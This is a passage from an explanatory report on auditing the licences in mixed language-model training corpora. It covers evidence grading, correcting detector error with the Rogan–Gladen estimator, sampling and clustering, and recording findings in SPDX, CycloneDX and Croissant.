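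With a list of domains, the auditor can do a rougher check by visiting each site, reading its terms and looking for a licence that covers all its text. But the template doesn't require page addresses or a crawl date for each page, so the auditor can't retrieve the exact versions the developer copied. The list may also omit nine tenths of the domains. These probably supply much less than nine tenths of the text, but they include most small sites, where an individual author's licence or objection is easiest to overlook.

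The domain list covers only pages that the developer scraped or had others scrape. A developer that downloaded pages from Common Crawl can name that archive as a public dataset instead. The auditor would then know where to find billions of pages but not which ones the developer kept after filtering.

Even so, a summary could help fill the gap in evidence in *Like Company v Google*. A publisher whose domain is on the list has good evidence that the developer collected some of its pages. The publisher would still have to show that a particular article was among them, and a small site's pages may have been collected even if its domain is not on the list.

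A licence scan requires the documents, or at least stable identifiers for them, and a record of which ones the developer used. The Common Pile's developers published the filtered data they trained their own models on, which goes well beyond what the law demands. GPT-NL's public corpus is also open to inspection, but the finished model was trained on a second, private collection too, which contains material that rights holders licensed specifically to the project. An outsider can scan only the public corpus and must rely on the developers' account of the private one.

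## Auditing a mixed corpus and estimating the error

An auditor with the full text of a corpus usually needs several of the methods described so far, because most large corpora mix code, hub datasets and web pages. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a typical mixture of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. The mixture combines two collections of web pages (DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu), the permissive part of The Stack v2, and Proof-Pile-2, a hub dataset of mathematical and scientific material. The paper calls all four sources permissively licensed. For the code, this refers to licences that a program assigned to individual files. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, it can refer only to the licence on the collection.

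### The procedure

1. Split the corpus by type of source. Compilations need splitting again. Proof-Pile-2 combines arXiv papers, web pages and code in the ratio 29:15:11, so a fifth of it needs a code scanner.
2. Recover an identifier for each item, so that anyone can find the original.
3. Run the matching detector on the original file or page, since cleaning may have removed the licence notice.
4. Record the declared licence, with its exact wording and position. Record any collection licence in a separate field.
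5. Trace the item's origin where possible and record a concluded licence, or state that the evidence doesn't support one.
6. Grade the evidence for that conclusion.
7. Check a random sample by hand and use the result to estimate the error.

| Material | Identifier | Detector | Main question for the hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | SWHID and repository | ScanCode on the file itself, then on the licence files above it | Did somebody copy the file from elsewhere? |
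| Hub dataset | Name and exact version | Tag, card and licence files | Who made the data, and from what? |
| Web page | Address and crawl date | Search for licence markers and opt-outs | What does the notice cover? |

Baack and colleagues recommend storing the evidence with each item, including the HTTP headers, the HTML metadata and the method used to determine the permissions. Recording the method lets a later auditor recheck only the items that an outdated scanner labelled.

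The licence table in an appendix to *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, separates these levels. It lists ODC-By for FineWeb-Edu, with a note on the separate rights in the pages. It lists the licence for SST-2, a set of film reviews, as "not specified", because the licence on the code that loads the reviews doesn't cover their text.

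### Grading the evidence

*Lit2Vec* (Amiri, Mohammad Jafari and colleagues, 2026) looked up the licences of 963,697 chemistry papers in three catalogues, Unpaywall, OpenAlex and Crossref, and accepted a licence only if at least two catalogues agreed and the third didn't contradict them. By this test, 582,683 papers (60.4%) had an acceptable licence. The remaining 39.6% includes papers whose licences were clear but too restrictive, so it overstates the rate of missing or conflicting information.

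The rule is easy to audit, but agreement between these catalogues is weaker evidence than it seems. OurResearch created both Unpaywall and OpenAlex, and both take data from Crossref, so a publisher's mistake in Crossref can appear in all three. Two sources should count as separate evidence only if they obtained the information separately.

A yes-or-no rule also hides the difference between a barely acceptable label and a very good one. An auditor could use a scale like this instead:

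| Grade | Evidence for the concluded licence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The rights holder's own statement, clearly covering the item, with the origin traced | Jane Doe's original file with her GPL notice |
| Moderate | A statement that clearly covers the item, but no trace of its origin | A source file with an MIT header |
| Weak | A label on something larger, or one added by a third party | A source file whose only licence is in the top folder |
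| None | No statement, or a conflict that nobody has resolved | A page with both "CC BY" and "All rights reserved" |

The hand check can test whether labels with weaker grades are wrong more often. If the weak labels are wrong no more often than the moderate ones, the auditor should merge the two grades.

### When the identifiers are missing

Deduplication can separate an item from its licence, because the builders may have kept a copy and deleted the original. If they saved a list of the duplicates, the auditor should compare the licences of every copy. Without a list, code is the easiest material to trace, because anyone can compute a file's SWHID from its bytes and look it up in Software Heritage, provided the builders didn't alter the file. For web text, the auditor has to search the likely crawls for a distinctive sentence, which takes far more computation.

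Splitting documents into short passages, or chunks, usually leaves the licence notice in only one chunk per document. Amiri and colleagues split the papers in their corpus into about 28.8 million chunks of up to 200 tokens. Builders can avoid the problem by running the detector before chunking and giving every chunk its document's identifier. If the identifiers are lost, an auditor may be able to rejoin neighbouring chunks, because builders often let them overlap (by 20 tokens in Amiri and colleagues' corpus).

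Rewritten text is the hardest to trace to its source. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of language models, reports that about three quarters of the tokens kept from two large web datasets were synthetic. The datasets' creators had generated rephrasings, English translations, and questions and answers from web pages. Nguyen and colleagues also included rephrased web text in MixtureVitae. Hashes and searches for shared phrases can't reliably match such text to the original page. A search by meaning can suggest candidates, but many pages report the same facts, so a close match is weak evidence.

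The source page's licence may still matter after a model has rewritten the text. A translation is normally an adaptation of the original work, whereas a question and answer may use only its facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Baack and colleagues therefore advise builders to document the source texts, prompts and models behind synthetic data. If nobody recorded the source page, the auditor should mark the concluded licence as undetermined. If the source dataset is known, the auditor can still estimate what share of the rewritten text came from licensed pages, as long as the builders chose pages without regard to licence. But without a record of the individual pages, nobody could find and remove the text derived from a particular author's page.

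### From the flagged share to the true share

The share of items that a detector flags can differ greatly from the true share, especially when the true share is small. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many web pages in a corpus have openly licensed text. Let *p* be the true share, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, which is the share of unlicensed pages that it wrongly flags. The flagged pages consist of licensed pages that the detector recognised, *pr* of the total, and unlicensed pages flagged by mistake, (1 − *p*)*f* of the total. The flagged share *q* is therefore

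q = pr + (1 − p)f

Moving *f* to the left gives q − f = p(r − f), so

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

The precision is pr/q, the correctly flagged pages divided by all flagged pages.

The following numbers are illustrative. In a corpus of a million pages, 2% have openly licensed text, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
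| Licensed | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Not licensed | 19,600 | 960,400 | 980,000 |
| Total | 37,600 | 962,400 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 3.76% of the pages, nearly twice the true share, and its precision is only about 48%. It wrongly flags just 2% of the unlicensed pages, but unlicensed pages outnumber licensed ones by 49 to 1, so it produces more false alarms than correct detections. An auditor who knew *r* and *f* could recover the true share as (3.76 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 0.02, or 2%.

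If half the pages were licensed, the same detector would have a precision of 98%. This is why the high precision in the C4Corpus test doesn't carry over to an ordinary crawl.

#### How well the auditor knows the error rates

Epidemiologists call the formula for *p* the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which earlier researchers measured on only 32 uninfected people.

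A licence audit can have the same problem. If the auditor scans *n* items and estimates *r* from *m* licensed items and *f* from *k* unlicensed ones, the approximate variance of *p* is

[q(1 − q)/n + r(1 − r)p²/m + f(1 − f)(1 − p)²/k] / (r − f)²

In the illustrative corpus, with *m* = 200 and *k* = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.5 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1% to 3%. Nearly all of this error comes from the last term, so reading more unlicensed pages would narrow the range, while scanning another million pages would hardly change it.

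The square root of this variance gives only a rough interval. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, and that several alternatives treat *r* and *f* as exactly known. Edwards and colleagues mention the bootstrap as one remedy. A program repeatedly redraws both the scanned items and the hand-checked ones, recalculating *p* each time.

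The formula also gives an impossible, negative share if *q* is smaller than *f*, which can happen by chance or because the auditor measured *f* on the wrong kind of material. For example, C4Corpus's program seems to have wrongly flagged two of the three unlicensed pages in its test, a false-positive rate of 67%. But it flagged only 1.1% of English pages in a sample of Common Crawl, so its false-positive rate there can't have been above 1.1% unless it was more likely to flag unlicensed pages than licensed ones.

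Even within this limit, the precision could be high or low. With perfect recall, 91% of the flagged pages would be correct at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only 9% at a rate of 1%. The auditor therefore has to measure *f* to within a fraction of a percentage point, separately for code, datasets and web pages, and ideally for each language too.

### Checking a random sample

Auditors can hand-check a sample from the corpus itself instead of using error rates measured elsewhere. The sample needs to include unflagged items, because flagged items alone give the precision but not the recall. The true share of licensed items is then the flagged share times its precision, plus the unflagged share times the proportion of unflagged items that are licensed. In the illustrative corpus, this is 1.8% + 0.2% = 2%.

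Missed licences are hard to measure by random sampling because they are rare among unflagged pages. A random sample of 300 unflagged pages from the illustrative corpus would contain fewer than one on average. The auditor can sample more heavily from pages that hint at a licence, such as those containing the words "Creative Commons", and then weight each group's result by its share of the unflagged pages.

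The weights can change the result a lot. When Jahanshahi and colleagues had students check World of Code's licence map, the sample had 291 projects with a matched licence and 289 without, and the students found licences in 22 of the unmatched projects. Counting all 580 projects equally gives the published initial recall of 91%. But about 83% of the projects in World of Code have no matched licence, compared with half of the sample. If the map missed licences in the same proportion of unmatched projects across World of Code as in the sample, recall would be only about 70%. This figure is rough because the 289 unmatched projects come from two groups and the published results don't separate their errors. Precision is unaffected, since it depends only on the matched projects.

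#### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *e*, the chance of this would be (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 1%. The auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. In a corpus of 100 million documents, there could still be about a million wrong labels. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for samples of more than 30, which is that after no events in *n* cases, the upper limit is 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 checks without an error.

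The limit also assumes that the reader notices every error. A reader who sees only the copied version of Doe's file, with its MIT licence, will confirm the wrong label. For at least part of the sample, the reader should therefore look for earlier copies and read the site's terms.

#### Errors that come in groups

Licence errors often affect a whole source at once. If a website's footer causes a detection error, the detector may mislabel every page on the site, and if a file has the wrong licence in one repository, other copies may have it too. An auditor learns no more from checking ten copies with the same error than from checking one.

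Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the *design effect*, which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives as

DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here *m* is the number of items from each source, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the sample size by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent checks. Suppose the 300 clean labels came from 30 websites, ten from each. If the labels on each site are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and DEFF is 10. The sample is then equivalent to only 30 independent checks, and the upper limit for the error rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If ρ is 0.5, the upper limit is about 5.5%.

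This correction isn't needed if the auditor draws each document independently from the entire corpus. The 1% limit then holds for the share of documents, however the errors cluster. But such a sample can miss a whole source. A website that supplies 0.5% of the documents has a 22% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300, and the auditor then wouldn't notice if all its labels were wrong.

A better plan is to group copies together and pages by site, check all the largest groups, and draw a random sample of the rest. Kandpal and colleagues checked the largest groups in this way when they reviewed the 1,000 largest domains. Doing so is worthwhile when a few sources dominate, as in *Don't Trust the Label*, where a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for most of the links to licensed models.

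### Documents, tokens and sources

The error rate depends on what the auditor counts. In another illustrative example, a corpus has 100 sources, and the only wrong labels are on the books in a digital library.

| Source | Sources | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum with short posts | 1 | 900,000 | 90 million |
| Blogs | 98 | 98,000 | 98 million |
| Library of long books | 1 | 1,000 | 100 million |
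| Share with wrong labels | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |

The share of sources shows how many publishers an auditor would have to contact, and the share of documents shows how many labels need correcting. The share of tokens best approximates how much the material contributes to training, but only if the developer uses every source equally often, as the developers of OPEN-1B did. Other developers repeat sources they consider valuable, and an auditor should then count those sources' tokens once for each repetition.

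Duplicates also affect the count. The two web collections in OPEN-1B overlap, and its developers didn't remove the pages that appear in both. An auditor who counts such a page twice will get the right share of training text but overstate the number of works.

### Recording the findings

Three formats can store the results so that other programs can read them. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program, and now cover AI models and datasets too. Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets.

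| Format | Licence | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3 | `hasDeclaredLicense` and `hasConcludedLicense` | Sources, suppliers and collection process |
| CycloneDX | `licenses` for each component | Training datasets in the model card; links to code, papers and downloads |
| Croissant | `license` for the dataset | Creator, publisher and web address; `rai:dataCollection` for how the creators gathered the data |

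SPDX fits the audit best. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), its dataset profile came out with version 3.0 in April 2024. For a record to conform to the profile, SPDX requires exactly one declared and one concluded licence for each dataset package. An auditor of a mixed corpus can meet this rule by making a separate package for each combination of source and licence and keeping the evidence for individual items in a linked table.

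A summary by SPDX refers to "concluded (detected) licenses", which could cause mistakes because a detected licence isn't yet a conclusion. A program that copied the scanner's output into the concluded field would record MIT there for the copy of Doe's file. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes the next version as a release candidate for testing, with an updated dataset profile and 76 types of relationship between items instead of 59.

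CycloneDX 1.6 also lets a record's creator mark a licence as declared or concluded. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The records named a licence for 73% of the models and a dataset for 39%. Only 32% had both, the minimum needed to compare a model's terms with those of its data.

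A filled field may also be useless. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) were more than placeholder text. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method affects which fields appear.

How often datasets come with licence information depends greatly on the design of the hosting site. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a description of the licence and terms for 48% of the sampled datasets on Hugging Face and 68% on Kaggle. It found one for every sampled dataset on OpenML and the UCI repository, whose metadata includes a place for it.

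Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant metadata files automatically, but these may leave out what an auditor needs. *Croissant Baker* (2026), which presents a rival tool, reports that when seven datasets were uploaded to both sites, neither generated the licence, citation, publication date or version. Hugging Face also gave no checksum for individual files, so the record couldn't prove which version of a file somebody had audited.

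When a dataset's licence is missing, the paper describing the dataset seldom supplies it. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) found a licence in only 24% of 102 dataset papers whose metadata people had checked, and in 19% of 500 others that a language model had read. They didn't count licences on the datasets' own pages, where some of the missing ones may be. More creators will soon have to produce metadata files, because NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made them compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026.

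Ordinary software has similar gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that tools for making software bills of materials differ sharply in how often they fill in licences and hashes. A 2025 draft from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would make both part of the required minimum.

### Published audits

No published audit appears to take a mixed corpus of code, hub datasets and web text through all these steps and report the error of the result. The closest work is by Kim and colleagues, whose AI agent traces datasets back to their sources. For example, UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings for chatbot answers, has an MIT label, and the agent rated it as low-risk for commercial use when considering only the dataset's own terms. After tracing its sources, which include Common Crawl and output from GPT-4, the agent moved it to the highest risk class. But the agent gives each dataset a single rating,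 including Common Crawl, so it can't separate the openly licensed pages from the rest. The researchers also didn't test its final ratings.

OPEN-1B would be a good candidate for a first full audit. Its developers name their sources and filters, The Stack v2 comes with SWHIDs, and FineWeb-Edu lists each page's URL and the crawl it came from. The developers call the training run "fully auditable", but they relied on the original datasets' licence labels without rechecking them.
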